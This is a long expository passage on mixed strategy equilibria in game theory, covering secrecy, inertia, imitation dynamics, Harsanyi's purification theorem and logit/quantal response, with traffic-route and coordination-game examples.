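Even a small chance of discovery is enough. Suppose player 1 thinks discovery will happen with probability t, and suppose player 2 otherwise shows heads half the time. Without discovery player 1 gets 0 whatever p is, so the overall expected payoff is −t|2p − 1|. For any t above zero, this is highest only at p = 1/2. Always showing heads and always showing tails still tie at −t each, but the even mixture now does better than both. This is possible because player 2 may react to the mixture itself, so the mixture's payoff is no longer just an average of the payoffs from heads and tails. If t is 1% and a dollar is at stake, player 1's expected loss from always showing heads is a cent per game.

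In *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, Reny and Robson (2004) apply this idea to general two-person games. Each player's type is the probability the player assigns to the opponent finding out the player's mixed strategy. They show that for nearly all games, any regular equilibrium (one that moves only slightly when payoffs change slightly) is close to an equilibrium of the game with these types in which almost every type has a strictly best strategy.

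Reny and Robson interpret a mixed strategy as a combination of one player's deliberate randomization and the other's uncertainty about which randomization to expect. Deliberate randomization occurs whenever the options used in equilibrium contain a cycle of best responses. Matching pennies has such a cycle, because each player's best response gives the other a reason to switch sides.

The coordination game has no such cycle, and there players would be glad if their plans leaked, since the other player would then match them. Let q be the probability that an opponent who has discovered nothing chooses A. A player of type t expects

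2q(1 − t) + 2t from A, and (1 − q)(1 − t) + t from B.

No mixture of A and B does better than the better of the two. A is better when t is above (1 − t)(1 − 3q), so players who think a leak more likely choose A and the others choose B. If types are spread evenly between 0 and 3%, the dividing line is at about 2% and 32.6% of types choose A, which is close to the 1/3 of the original mixed equilibrium. The share gets closer to 1/3 as the range of types shrinks. Only a player exactly on the dividing line is indifferent. Nobody in this version randomizes, so the probability of about 1/3 reflects only the other player's uncertainty about t.

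Secrecy is the only reply so far that gives players a reason to keep to particular proportions. But it adds a possibility that the original game lacks, and if t is exactly zero, players are indifferent again. The addition seems natural in matching pennies, because a player has good reason to worry about an opponent who is good at guessing. It is less natural in traffic. With a continuum of drivers, nobody gains by learning which road one driver will take, so drivers have no reason to keep their choices secret.

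### Staying put unless there is something to gain

Another reply is that indifferent people do nothing. If drivers switch only when the other road is strictly faster, a population that reaches the one-to-two split will stay there. Smith's 1984 traffic rule makes this assumption. Li and colleagues report that in 1994 the economists Jonas Björnerstedt and Jörgen Weibull found the same assumption implicit in Nash's account.

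This inertia is believable for commuters, because searching for another route takes effort and brings no reward at a tie. It also explains more than the population reading alone, because it gives established drivers a definite tie-breaking rule, which is to keep their current route. But it requires an earlier choice to repeat, so it doesn't explain how newcomers choose, or how two people play matching pennies once.

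Li and colleagues object that inertia rules out exploration. In most learning models, drivers choose based on past experience, and a driver who never tries road 1 has no experience of it. They consider forbidding all exploration a strong assumption, which modelers need only because the equilibrium would otherwise suffer from Harsanyi's instability.

The damage from exploration is easy to calculate. Suppose each driver tries the other road on a small fraction e of days and otherwise keeps to the usual one. If a third of drivers usually take road 1, its actual share is

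(1/3)(1 − e) + (2/3)e = 1/3 + e/3,

because there are twice as many drivers on road 2 to come exploring. Road 1 is then slower by e hours. If drivers explore one day in twenty, that is three minutes.

Inertia can still be part of the reply. A three-minute difference gives some of road 1's regular users a reason to change their usual road. Once the share of drivers who regularly use road 1 has fallen to about 31.5%, explorers from road 2 bring its actual share back up to a third, and the roads tie again. So a population can explore and still be in equilibrium, provided that drivers are inert about their *usual* road and explore at a steady rate. Smith's rule does not allow for this, since it moves drivers directly from slower routes to faster ones and assumes they know the current travel times on both.

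If drivers are more inert than the theory requires, the equilibrium split is no longer the only one that can last. Li and colleagues cite a 1999 laboratory experiment by Mahmassani and Liu, in which travelers changed routes only if the time they would save exceeded some threshold. If the threshold on the two roads is three minutes, any share between 31.7% and 35% on road 1 can last indefinitely, because no driver would save enough time to switch. The equilibrium split is in this range, but traffic need not settle there. Mahmassani and Chang, who had introduced an equilibrium concept with such thresholds in 1987, called this lack of uniqueness "the most disturbing question", since planners want a definite forecast of traffic.

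### Copying other people

Björnerstedt and Weibull proposed an alternative in which people keep switching even when they are indifferent. Li and colleagues describe it as a process of imitation. A person is more likely to switch to an option the better it pays and the more people already use it. Among equally good options, the more popular one attracts more imitators because there are more examples of it to copy.

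A simple version for the two roads shows why this preserves the equilibrium. Let a share x of the drivers use road 1. Each day a fraction m of all drivers, drawn evenly from both roads, reconsider. Each of them asks one randomly met driver which road they took and, if the two roads were equally fast, copies the answer. A driver who reconsiders was on road 1 with probability x and meets someone from road 2 with probability 1 − x, so the expected share of all drivers moving from road 1 to road 2 is

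m · x · (1 − x).

In the other direction, the driver was on road 2 with probability 1 − x and meets someone from road 1 with probability x, which gives

m · (1 − x) · x.

When a third of drivers are on road 1 (x = 1/3) and a tenth of drivers reconsider, about 2.2% of all drivers move each way, so the expected shares don't change. If the same drivers tossed coins instead, 1.7% would leave road 1 and 3.3% would join it.

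Arbitrary tie-breaking rules fail because the fraction of drivers they send to road 1 equals 1/3 only by coincidence. With copying it is no coincidence, because that fraction is always the current share, whatever it happens to be. But this also means that copying at a tie does nothing to steer traffic *towards* 1/3. For that, drivers must be readier to copy someone who had a faster trip. Suppose they copy with probability c + kΔ, where c and k are positive constants and Δ is the time they would have saved on the other road. The net movement to road 1 is then

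2km · x(1 − x)(1 − 3x),

which is positive when x is between 0 and 1/3 and negative when it is between 1/3 and 1. So traffic moves back towards equilibrium from either side. It can't do so if one road is empty, because then there is nobody on that road to copy. If all drivers start on road 1, they stay there with a two-hour trip.

With a finite number of drivers, the shares are constant only on average. If 30 out of 300 drivers reconsider each day at the equilibrium, the number on road 1 typically changes by three or four. If drivers copied others regardless of travel time, these changes would accumulate until, eventually, everyone was on the same road. When drivers favor faster trips, the number keeps moving back towards 100.

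In matching pennies, play may not return to equilibrium after a disturbance. Suppose members of each group copy one another, with a probability proportional to the payoff gain. In the limit of very large groups who revise gradually, the shares showing heads, p in one group and q in the other, move so that p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant. After a disturbance, the shares therefore circle the equilibrium forever without converging to it. If people instead gradually switch to best responses, the shares spiral in to the equilibrium.

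Li and colleagues credit Björnerstedt and Weibull's process with resolving Harsanyi's instability without inertia or random errors. Their reservation is that travelers would have to know how many people use each route, which is not public knowledge. Asking one random driver gets around that problem, because the chance of meeting a road 1 user equals road 1's share. This works only if the meetings are random. If a third of drivers use road 1 but are twice as likely as the others to talk about their commute, they will supply half of the answers, and copying those answers will have the same effect as tossing a fair coin.

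The drivers also have to be willing to copy. At the tie, a driver who ignores the answer and takes the road with the better view arrives just as early. Imitation is therefore a tie-breaking rule that maintains the equilibrium if drivers follow it, but they lose nothing by not following it.

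## Small private payoff differences and the purification theorem

Harsanyi's own remedy was to deny that the options really tie. The payoffs in a game describe only roughly what people care about, and a player may have a slight leaning towards one option that the others can't observe. In the 1973 paper that raised the problem, Harsanyi represented these leanings as small random shocks to the payoffs and called the result a disturbed game. Almost every player in a disturbed game has a single best response. As the shocks shrink, how often players choose each option approaches its probability in the mixed equilibrium. Economists call this purification, because players who use only pure strategies reproduce a mixed one.

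### The coordination game with private tastes

In the coordination game, both players get 2 if they meet at A, 1 if they meet at B and nothing if they miss each other. Suppose each player also has a private taste for A, written s, which adds e·s to that player's payoff from choosing A. The number e sets the size of the shocks. Chance determines s separately for each player, and a negative s means that the player leans towards B. (Players could have a taste for each option, but only the difference between the two would matter.)

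| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + e·s₁, 2 + e·s₂ | e·s₁, 0 |
| B | 0, e·s₂ | 1, 1 |

Players know their own taste but only the distribution of the other's. Let F(x) be the probability that a taste is x or less, and let q now be the probability that a player chooses B. Against such an opponent, A pays 2(1 − q) + e·s and B pays q, so A is better when

e·s > 3q − 2.

The best response is therefore a cutoff strategy: choose A if s is above (3q − 2)/e, and B if it is below. This is a pure strategy, because it assigns one definite option to each taste. To the opponent, who can't see s, it looks like a random choice that gives B the probability F((3q − 2)/e). If both players use the same cutoff, that probability must equal q, so

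eF⁻¹(q) = 3q − 2,

where F⁻¹(q) is the taste that a fraction q of players fall below.

Suppose all tastes between −1 and 1 are equally likely. Then F⁻¹(q) is 2q − 1, and the solution is

q = (2 − e)/(3 − 2e).

The table shows what happens as the shocks get smaller. The two payoff columns leave out the players' private tastes.

| Size of shocks, e | Probability of B, q | Cutoff for s | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
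|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 0.1 | 0.679 | 0.357 | 0.643 | 0.679 |
| 0.01 | 0.668 | 0.336 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| Limit as e → 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

In every row but the last, a player is indifferent only if their taste is exactly at the cutoff, which has probability zero. Any other player would lose by switching. Both players choosing A and both choosing B also remain equilibria when e is below 1, because the shocks are then too small to make either player switch.

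The last two columns show why the split is unequal. If A and B had the same payoff apart from tastes, half the players would lean towards A and half towards B. For two thirds to choose B, its payoff has to be slightly higher, by just enough that players with a mild taste for A choose B instead. That gap is about a third of e. It shrinks with the shocks but stays positive as long as there are any, and its ratio to the size of the shocks determines the split. Logit response works in the same way, with one particular distribution for the shocks.

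The limit doesn't depend on the tastes being balanced between the options. In *Lecture 14*, Pei (2023) works through a battle of the sexes in which each player gets a private bonus, between 0 and e, for choosing player 1's favorite meeting place. Without the bonus, each player goes to their own favorite place with probability 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium, so player 2 goes to player 1's favorite with probability 1/3. At e = 0.1, player 1 goes there with probability 0.652 and player 2 with probability 0.330, both slightly less often than without the bonus. This is because each player's probabilities have to make the other's cutoff type indifferent, and a player with a bonus for one place is indifferent only if the opponent is less likely to be there. As e shrinks, the probabilities approach 2/3 and 1/3.

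Private tastes have the same effect in the two-road example. Suppose a driver's liking for road 1 is worth anything from −3 to 3 minutes of travel time, with all values equally likely. In equilibrium, road 1 carries 33.9% of the traffic and takes 58 seconds longer than road 2, so the drivers who choose it are those whose liking for it is worth more than 58 seconds. If tastes range only from −1 to 1 minute, road 1 carries 33.5% of the traffic and takes 20 seconds longer.

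### The theorem

The general result covers any game with finitely many players and options. Govindan, Reny and Robson (2003) proved it under weaker conditions than Harsanyi's in *A short proof of Harsanyi's purification theorem*. In their version, each player privately learns a list of shocks, one for every combination of options the players might choose. Different players' shocks are independent. The probability that a player's shocks leave two options tied must be zero, whatever strategies the others use. Any distribution with a density meets this condition.

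If the shocks shrink to zero along a sequence of disturbed games, then for any regular equilibrium of the original game, the disturbed games far enough along the sequence have pure-strategy equilibria whose outcome probabilities converge to those of the original equilibrium.

The purification theorem combines two claims that need different assumptions. The first, that players in a disturbed game almost always have a unique best response, depends only on the shocks. The second, called approachability, is that disturbed games have equilibria close to the original one, and it also requires the original equilibrium to be regular. Where both claims hold, the equilibria of a single sequence of disturbed games approach every equilibrium of the original game. In the coordination game, for example, the solutions of the one equation for q approach all three equilibria.

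The converse is easier to prove. *A theory of regular Markov perfect equilibria in dynamic stochastic games* (Doraszelski and Escobar, 2010) shows that if the equilibria of the disturbed games converge, they converge to an equilibrium of the original game. Purification therefore can't produce spurious equilibria, although it can miss ones that aren't regular. The result is for games that continue over many periods, which include single-period games as a special case.

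### Regular equilibria

To test for regularity, write the indifference condition as a set of equations. For each player, pick one option that the player uses in the equilibrium and compare every other option with it. The probability of the other option, multiplied by its payoff advantage over the chosen one, must be zero, since either the player never uses that option or the two tie. In the coordination game, let q₁ and q₂ be the two players' probabilities of choosing B. Comparing B with A gives

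q₁(3q₂ − 2) = 0 and q₂(3q₁ − 2) = 0.

The Jacobian is the table of slopes of these expressions with respect to q₁ and q₂. Its determinant is

(3q₂ − 2)(3q₁ − 2) − 9q₁q₂.

The determinant is −4 at the mixed equilibrium, where both probabilities are 2/3, and 4 at both-A. At both-B, where the comparison has to start from B instead, it is 1. None of these is zero, so all three equilibria are regular. A small change in the payoffs therefore moves each equilibrium only slightly, without making it vanish or split.

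Doraszelski and Escobar also point out that every strict equilibrium is regular, and that in every regular equilibrium the players use all their best responses with positive probability. In Osborne's textbook game, the equilibrium where player 2 has three options worth 5/2 each but uses only two is therefore not regular. Even a tiny bonus for the unused option would make it player 2's only best response.

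Harsanyi showed that if all the payoffs in a game were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of getting a game with an irregular equilibrium would be zero. But as *Empirical Equilibrium* (2018) points out, "Games of interest are not randomly chosen." The rules of an auction or a voting procedure, or the order of moves in a game, can make payoffs exactly equal, which would almost never happen in a random draw. For example, if the first player can end a game at once, the second player's plan makes no difference in that case, so the payoffs in several cells of the table must be identical.

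### How the proof works

The first step is to show that a disturbed game has an equilibrium in pure strategies. Given any list of probabilities for the players' options, each player has a single best response under nearly every possible set of shocks, so we can calculate how often each option will be best. These frequencies form a new list of probabilities. Because ties have probability zero, the new list changes continuously with the old one, so a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees that some list reproduces itself. That list describes an equilibrium in which players strictly prefer their chosen option under almost every set of shocks.

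The harder step is to find such a list near a given regular equilibrium. The coordination game shows the idea with one variable. When both players choose B with the same probability q, the original equilibrium solves f(q) = 0 and the disturbed one solves h(q) = 0, where

f(q) = q(3q − 2) and h(q) = F((3q − 2)/e) − q.

When e = 0.1 and tastes are spread evenly between −1 and 1, f is −0.12 and h is −0.6 at q = 0.6. At q = 0.7, f is 0.07 and h is 0.3. Both functions go from negative to positive, so h must be zero somewhere in between, and this solution is the 0.679 in the table. With smaller shocks, the same argument works on a narrower interval around 2/3, so the disturbed equilibrium must move closer to the original.

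With more players and options, a small region replaces the interval, and Govindan and colleagues use a result from topology instead of comparing signs. Suppose f has a single zero inside the region, with a nonzero Jacobian determinant, and no weighted average of f and h is zero on the boundary. Then h also has a zero inside. Most of the proof consists of checking the boundary condition for small shocks.

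The argument uses regularity in two ways. First, a nonzero determinant means that f crosses zero instead of just touching it, so small enough changes to f don't remove the zero. The function x² only touches zero at x = 0, and adding any positive number removes that zero. Second, any option a player doesn't use in equilibrium must be strictly worse than the ones they do use, so small shocks seldom lead anyone to choose it. If an unused option tied with the ones in use, even the smallest shocks could lead players to choose it often.

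### Equilibria that depend on a dominated option

The theorem fails, for example, if the payoff from meeting at B drops from 1 to 0. Both-B remains an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone still gets 0. But B is now weakly dominated by A, meaning it never gives a higher payoff than A and sometimes gives a lower one.

Suppose each player has a private taste s for A, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. A player who is certain that the other will choose B chooses A whenever s is positive, which is half the time. But against an opponent who chooses A half the time, A is worth 1 more than B before tastes are counted, so everyone chooses A. Both-A is the only equilibrium that remains, however small the tastes are. Every slope in the regularity equations for both-B is zero, so the determinant is also zero.

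The equilibrium in which both players choose B would survive if their tastes always favored B. Some sequences of disturbed games therefore approach it and others don't, whereas a regular equilibrium can be approached with *any* shrinking shocks that meet the theorem's conditions. An equilibrium that needs a particular kind of shock depends on information that isn't in the original game.

### Transfers between generations

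Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, found a more surprising failure. In a simple version of the model, everyone lives for two periods. The young have two units of a good that can't be stored, and the old have none. Each young person can give one unit to the current old person. Suppose giving a unit lowers a young person's payoff by 1 and receiving one in old age raises it by 2, so everyone would gain from a custom of giving.

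If everybody knows the whole history, the custom can sustain itself. Young people give as long as nobody has ever failed to, so anyone who keeps both units gets nothing in old age.

Now suppose that young people see only whether the previous young person gave. A rule of giving only to those who gave fails because nobody would want to refuse the others. A young person who refuses will look selfish to the next generation, which doesn't know the reason, and will get nothing. Giving lowers a young person's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 2 later, so it is better to give even to someone who didn't. As no one then punishes selfishness, the custom collapses. Bhaskar proved that no pure-strategy equilibrium sustains transfers under limited information of this kind.

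A mixed strategy restores the custom. Suppose young people always give if they saw a gift, and give with probability 1/2 if they didn't. Someone who gives gives up 1 and receives 2, for a net gain of 1. Someone who keeps both units loses nothing and receives 2 half the time, for an average gain of 1. Everyone is therefore indifferent and willing to follow the rule, and if the first person gives, so does everyone after them.

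Harsanyi's remedy can't sustain giving in this model. It would assign each young person a small private taste for generosity, so that after a missing gift the more generous half give and the rest don't. But what a young person saw has no effect on their own payoffs, because the next generation will see only what *they* do. A young person with a given taste therefore makes the same choice after seeing a gift as after seeing none. The proportion who give must be the same in both cases, so giving when young doesn't make a gift in old age more likely. If the private tastes are small, everyone keeps both units.

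Bhaskar's result also holds for longer but still limited memories, and Pei goes through the proof. The oldest action that a young person can see will be invisible to the next generation, so once there are shocks it cannot affect the young person's choice. The same reasoning then applies to the next-oldest action, and so on until no past action matters.

The mixed equilibrium depends on players breaking ties according to what happened in the past. Any small private taste for giving or keeping breaks those ties instead, regardless of the past. The equilibrium is irregular because someone who has just seen a gift is indifferent between giving and keeping but never keeps.

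### Other ties that carry information

Barton (2022), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, gives a useful test for whether shocks can reproduce a mixture: each option in the mixture should be strictly best after some small change in the other players' behavior. The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game passes, because A is strictly best if the other player is slightly more likely to choose A, and B is strictly best if the other player is slightly less likely to. The rule for transfers fails, because no change in how the next generation behaves would give a young person a strict reason to treat a giver and a non-giver differently.

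Barton applies the test to advice. A sender knows something that the receiver doesn't, and sends a message that doesn't directly affect the sender's own payoff. Suppose the sender's preferences are public and don't depend on the truth, as with a seller who earns the same commission on two products. The seller is indifferent, so they can recommend the product that suits the customer, and the customer can rely on the recommendation. But if the seller has a slight private preference for selling one product, they will recommend it to everybody. Diehl and Kuzmics showed in 2021 that slight uncertainty about the sender's preferences eliminates the informative equilibria in an earlier model of this kind, and Barton extends the result to games with finitely many actions.

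A slight concern for the truth can restore some of these equilibria if it outweighs the private tastes. In Barton's model with two states of the world, both empathy for the receiver and a dislike of lying can do this. These motives don't always work with more states, and empathy sometimes prevents persuasion because the sender doesn't want to lead the receiver into a harmful mistake. So breaking ties honestly requires a motive connected with the truth.

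### Games that continue over time

Doraszelski and Escobar study Markov perfect equilibria in games that continue over time. In these equilibria, players' choices depend on the current state but not on how it came about. They prove that, for almost all payoffs, every such equilibrium is regular, and players with small private shocks in each period can reproduce it.

One of their examples has two firms in a market that is profitable for only one. Suppose a duopolist earns nothing, a monopolist earns 1 per period, a firm that leaves gets 5 for its equipment, and money one period later is worth 10% less. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm leaves with probability 1/9 per period while both remain. It is hard to imagine a firm making this decision at random. But if the resale value of its equipment varies slightly from period to period, and only the firm knows the current value, it can leave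 when the value is in roughly the top ninth of its range, and its exit will still look random to its rival.

Purification works for the firms because a competitor's presence affects profits, whereas players in Bhaskar's model have to respond to a past action that no longer affects anyone's payoff. The same difficulty arises in the repeated prisoners' dilemma, where two players do better by both cooperating but each has a short-run reason to defect. Doraszelski and Escobar report that Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris found a continuum of belief-free equilibria there that no small shocks can reproduce. But mixing isn't always a problem in that game. Doraszelski and Escobar describe an equilibrium in which both players cooperate with a fixed probability until somebody defects, then defect forever. They show that this equilibrium is regular if the players are patient enough.

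*A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2012) uses the failures of purification to argue for Markov equilibria. Economists often assume that players ignore irrelevant history because this makes models simpler. The assumption is better justified if players with limited memories and small private payoff shocks can't condition their actions on that history anyway.

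Purification can fail in simple finite games as well as in long or infinite ones. In a 2000 paper, Bhaskar described a simple finite game with sequential moves whose mixed equilibria are irregular and cannot be purified by small private payoff shocks, even for typical payoffs at the end of each line of play.

In *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024) ask which equilibria survive when the shocks apply to every possible ending of a game with sequential moves. They call a strategy profile purifiable if at least one sequence of shrinking shocks approaches it, and strongly purifiable if every sequence does. They use backward induction, which solves the last move first and works back to the start, as their benchmark. If no player moves more than once along any line of play, the backward-induction solution is strongly purifiable and no other profile is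 purifiable.

When players move more than once, their earlier moves can reveal information about their shocks. In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or leave it for the other. Under backward induction, player 1 takes it at once. If player 1 leaves the pot instead, player 2 learns something about player 1's shocks, even if the shocks are independent and tiny, and can't be confident that player 1 will follow backward induction next time. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe find that every purifiable profile still leads to the backward-induction outcome, but the players' plans for later moves can differ from backward induction, and the backward-induction plans are not strongly purifiable. If each player's shocks all have the same distribution, the backward-induction plans are strongly purifiable and no other plans are purifiable. The exact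 form of the shocks can therefore matter even when they are vanishingly small.

### Pure strategies without strict preferences

Radner and Rosenthal (1982) studied a weaker kind of purification, which doesn't change the payoffs. Players observe private signals unrelated to the game, such as the exact time they woke up, and base their choices on them. If each player's signal can take a continuous range of values and is independent of the other players' information, then every equilibrium has a counterpart in pure strategies with the same outcomes. In matching pennies, each player could show heads after waking up at an even-numbered second and tails otherwise.

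Suppose players show heads if they woke at an even-numbered second and tails otherwise. This rule answers the complaint that people don't toss coins, but it doesn't solve Harsanyi's problem, because a player who woke at an even-numbered second loses nothing by showing tails. Players have a reason to follow such a rule only if it depends on shocks to their payoffs.

Even the weaker result can fail if the signals are related. In Radner and Rosenthal's example, two players of matching pennies see numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and all pairs in which x₁ is no larger than x₂ are equally likely. Given x₁, player 1 therefore considers all values of x₂ between x₁ and 1 equally likely. In equilibrium, player 1 must expect heads with probability 1/2 for almost every x₁, because player 1 could otherwise win more than the game's value. So player 2 must show heads on exactly half of the interval from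 x₁ to 1 for almost every x₁. No pure strategy can satisfy this condition, because moving the start of the interval slightly to the right can remove a small piece on which player 2 shows almost entirely heads or almost entirely tails, leaving the rest unevenly divided.

A pure strategy can still closely approximate a mixed one. Player 2 could divide the range into a thousand equal pieces and alternate between heads and tails from one piece to the next. Unless x₁ is very near 1, player 1 then expects heads with a probability extremely close to 1/2 and can gain almost nothing from knowing x₁. In *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (1983), Aumann and four colleagues showed that, under fairly weak conditions on players' information, a pure strategy can replace any mixed strategy without appreciably changing anyone's expected payoff, whatever the others do. Under still weaker conditions,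 a game with a mixed equilibrium also has a combination of pure strategies from which no player can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating. *On the Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies in Games with Infinite Action Sets* (2021) extends approximate purification to games in which players have infinitely many options.

Correlation has a much larger effect when the private information concerns payoffs. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) compared independent shocks with highly correlated ones. Suppose both players of the coordination game receive the same bonus for choosing A, but each observes it with a small independent error. Suppose also that the bonus could be large enough, or negative enough, to determine a player's best choice regardless of what the other does. A player whose observation is at a cutoff thinks the other's is about equally likely to be above or below it, and so expects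 A with probability 1/2. If the bonus is near zero, A is then worth 1 and B only 1/2. The player therefore prefers A, so no cutoff can be near zero, and both the mixed equilibrium and the one where both choose B disappear. With independent shocks, all three equilibria remain, because a player at the cutoff can expect A with probability 1/3.

Small differences in payoffs support a mixed equilibrium only if they are mostly private to each player. For example, two drivers' preferences about a road may be nearly independent if they depend on the scenery, but much less independent if both drivers have just heard the same weather forecast.

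### Weak incentives and exact beliefs

One might object that Harsanyi justified only an approximation. With any positive e, the players are in an equilibrium of a slightly different game, and at e = 0 they are indifferent again. Doraszelski and Escobar answer that the original game is an idealization of nearby games with a little uncertainty about payoffs. On this view the tie is unrealistic, and the 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium is a good estimate of what people whose payoffs vary slightly will do. This is a good defense of using mixed equilibria to describe behavior. But it gives somebody whose payoffs are exactly those in the table no reason to mix, so Harsanyi's original argument still applies to that person.

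The incentives are also very weak when the shocks are small. At e = 0.01, a player's preferred option in the coordination game beats the other by an average of 0.0056, which is less than 1% of the expected payoff. In practice, people may not notice such small differences. This doesn't matter in the theory, where a player follows any strict preference and s already includes anything else that might sway the choice, such as effort or habit.

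Suppose players can't detect a difference of less than 0.002. At e = 0.01, a fifth of them can't tell A from B. If those players toss coins, the shares stay the same, because as many switch from A to B as from B to A. But if they all take A because it comes first on the list, the share choosing B falls from 67% to 57%, and A becomes better for everybody. The equilibrium would adjust only if the others allowed for this habit. If e falls below 0.0015, nobody in the equilibrium can tell the options apart, and arbitrary tie-breaking is as damaging as it was without shocks. So the private differences have to be small compared with the payoffs in the table but large compared with the differences players overlook.

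A more serious problem is that the players' beliefs have to be very accurate. If tastes are spread evenly between −1 and 1, players with different tastes make different choices only when the probability they expect of B is within e/3 of 2/3. At e = 0.01, the range is 66.3% to 67%. Whatever their tastes, players who expect 66% will all choose A, and players who expect 68% will all choose B. Smaller shocks bring the equilibrium closer to the original one, but they also require more accurate beliefs.

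Players could calculate the right belief if they knew the distribution of tastes, but a mistake about that distribution can move their play far from equilibrium. Suppose e is 0.1 and everyone thinks tastes run from −1 to 1, so they use the cutoff of 0.357. If tastes in fact run from 0 to 1, only 36% of players will choose B instead of the expected 68%. With correct information they would use a different cutoff, and 69% would choose B. Purification therefore requires players to know the distribution of tastes or to have learned the resulting frequencies. It doesn't depend on a lucky distribution, unlike the birthday rule for drivers, which depended on the pattern of births.

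In the coordination game, small errors in expectations also grow. At e = 0.1, equilibrium requires players to expect B with probability 0.679. If they expect 0.67 instead, 55% of them will choose B. If they all see this and respond, all of them will choose A. The disturbed equilibrium is as locally unstable as the mixed equilibrium it approximates, even though each player would do strictly worse by deviating alone.

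On the two roads, errors correct themselves as long as few drivers respond at a time. Suppose tastes are worth up to three minutes of travel time and too many drivers have taken road 1, so it carries 35% of the traffic instead of 33.9%. It is then three minutes slower than road 2, and practically no one likes it enough to choose it. Drivers who reconsider will take road 2 until the difference in travel time falls to 58 seconds. At that point, drivers whose preference for road 1 is worth more than 58 seconds have a reason to stay on it, and the others are better off on road 2.

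## Logit response and what it does to a tie

Private tastes make a player's choice look random to everyone else. Logit response leaves the tastes out and starts from the probabilities. If a player's options have payoffs u₁, u₂, …, uₖ, the player takes option i with probability

pᵢ = exp(r·uᵢ) / [exp(r·u₁) + exp(r·u₂) + … + exp(r·uₖ)].

In the road example, the payoff is minus the cost, since less is better. When the sensitivity r is 0, every exponential equals 1, so all options are equally likely. As r grows, the probability of an option that beats all the others approaches 1, and choice approaches best response. If one of two roads takes six minutes longer, a driver takes the slower road 47.5% of the time at r = 1, 27% at r = 10, and about once in 22,000 trips at r = 100.

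Those values of r are for costs in hours. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, point out that the sensitivity r has units of one over the payoff, so r = 60 with costs in hours means the same as r = 1 with costs in minutes. We therefore can't tell from r how careful people are unless we know the payoffs' units.

The idea came from experiments on perception. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) describes the standard case, in which someone has to say which of two lights is brighter. People seldom get it wrong when one is much brighter, but their chance of getting it right falls to nearly one half as the difference disappears.

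### Two derivations of the formula

The first derivation adds random errors to the payoffs. Suppose a driver perceives the cost of road i as cᵢ − εᵢ/r and takes the road with the lowest perceived cost. The errors εᵢ are independent draws from the extreme-value distribution, where a draw is at most z with probability exp(−exp(−z)).

The road with the lowest perceived cost is the one with the lowest value of exp(r·cᵢ)·Tᵢ, where Tᵢ = exp(−εᵢ). The probability that Tᵢ is larger than t is exp(−t), so Tᵢ has the same distribution as the waiting time for a random event that happens once per unit of time on average. Multiplying this waiting time by exp(r·cᵢ) changes the event's rate to exp(−r·cᵢ). The driver therefore chooses the road whose event happens first. The probability that a particular road's event happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the logit formula.

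The standard deviation of the error in each road's cost is about 1.28/r, or 7.7 minutes at r = 10 and 46 seconds at r = 100. The extreme-value distribution is convenient mainly because it gives a simple formula, which normally distributed errors do not, although they produce a very similar curve, called probit.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, interpret the errors either as mistakes in working out the payoffs or as real features of the options that the model leaves out. Both interpretations give the same probabilities but have different welfare consequences. For example, a driver who takes the slower road by mistake has lost time, but one who takes it for the view may be no worse off.

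The second derivation doesn't need errors. Suppose the driver chooses the probabilities directly and likes them to be spread out. The usual measure of spread is entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is zero when one option has probability 1 and highest when all options are equally likely. The driver maximizes

Σ pᵢuᵢ − (1/r) Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

A small increase in pᵢ changes this total at the rate uᵢ − (ln pᵢ + 1)/r. At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every option, since otherwise the driver could gain by moving probability from one option to another. So ln pᵢ − r·uᵢ is the same for every option, and pᵢ is proportional to exp(r·uᵢ).

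Bland and Turocy mention a literal version of this, in which players enjoy randomizing. They also show that, for fixed payoffs, logit probabilities are the most random that earn at least a given total payoff, with r setting the rate at which players give up randomness for payoff. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, compares the entropy derivation with Matějka and McKay's (2015) theory of rational inattention, in which learning about the options is costly. In that theory the formula also gives extra weight to options that looked good beforehand, so two options that turn out equally good can have different probabilities.

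A taste for entropy removes Harsanyi's instability because only one mixture maximizes the total, so a player who changes the proportions loses something. When two roads tie, however, the best mixture is half and half, which is not the mixture the equilibrium requires. At r = 10, a driver who mixes one to two between tied roads does worse than one who tosses a fair coin, by the equivalent of 20 seconds of travel time.

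### Equilibrium when everyone responds noisily

In a game, payoffs depend on the other players' probabilities, so the formula alone doesn't determine a player's choice probabilities. We can take any list of choice probabilities, one for each option of each player, work out the expected payoffs, and apply the response rule to get a new list. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, called a list that this procedure leaves unchanged a quantal response equilibrium. One always exists, by the same fixed-point argument as for disturbed games. In such an equilibrium, each player correctly anticipates how noisily the others choose and responds to those probabilities.

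If the errors are private tastes, a logit equilibrium is an equilibrium of a disturbed game like Harsanyi's. McKelvey and Palfrey kept the errors and estimated their size from data instead of letting them shrink to zero, as Harsanyi did.

Transport researchers had already defined the same equilibrium for traffic. Daganzo and Sheffi (1977), in *On Stochastic Models of Traffic Assignment*, extended Wardrop's criterion to drivers who perceive travel times with random errors. In their stochastic user equilibrium, no driver believes that changing routes would shorten the trip, although it might.

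Li and colleagues credit Fisk (1980) with an equivalent minimization problem for the logit version. For the two roads, where a share x of the drivers takes road 1, the quantity to minimize is

x² + (1 − x)²/2 + (1/r)·[x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)].

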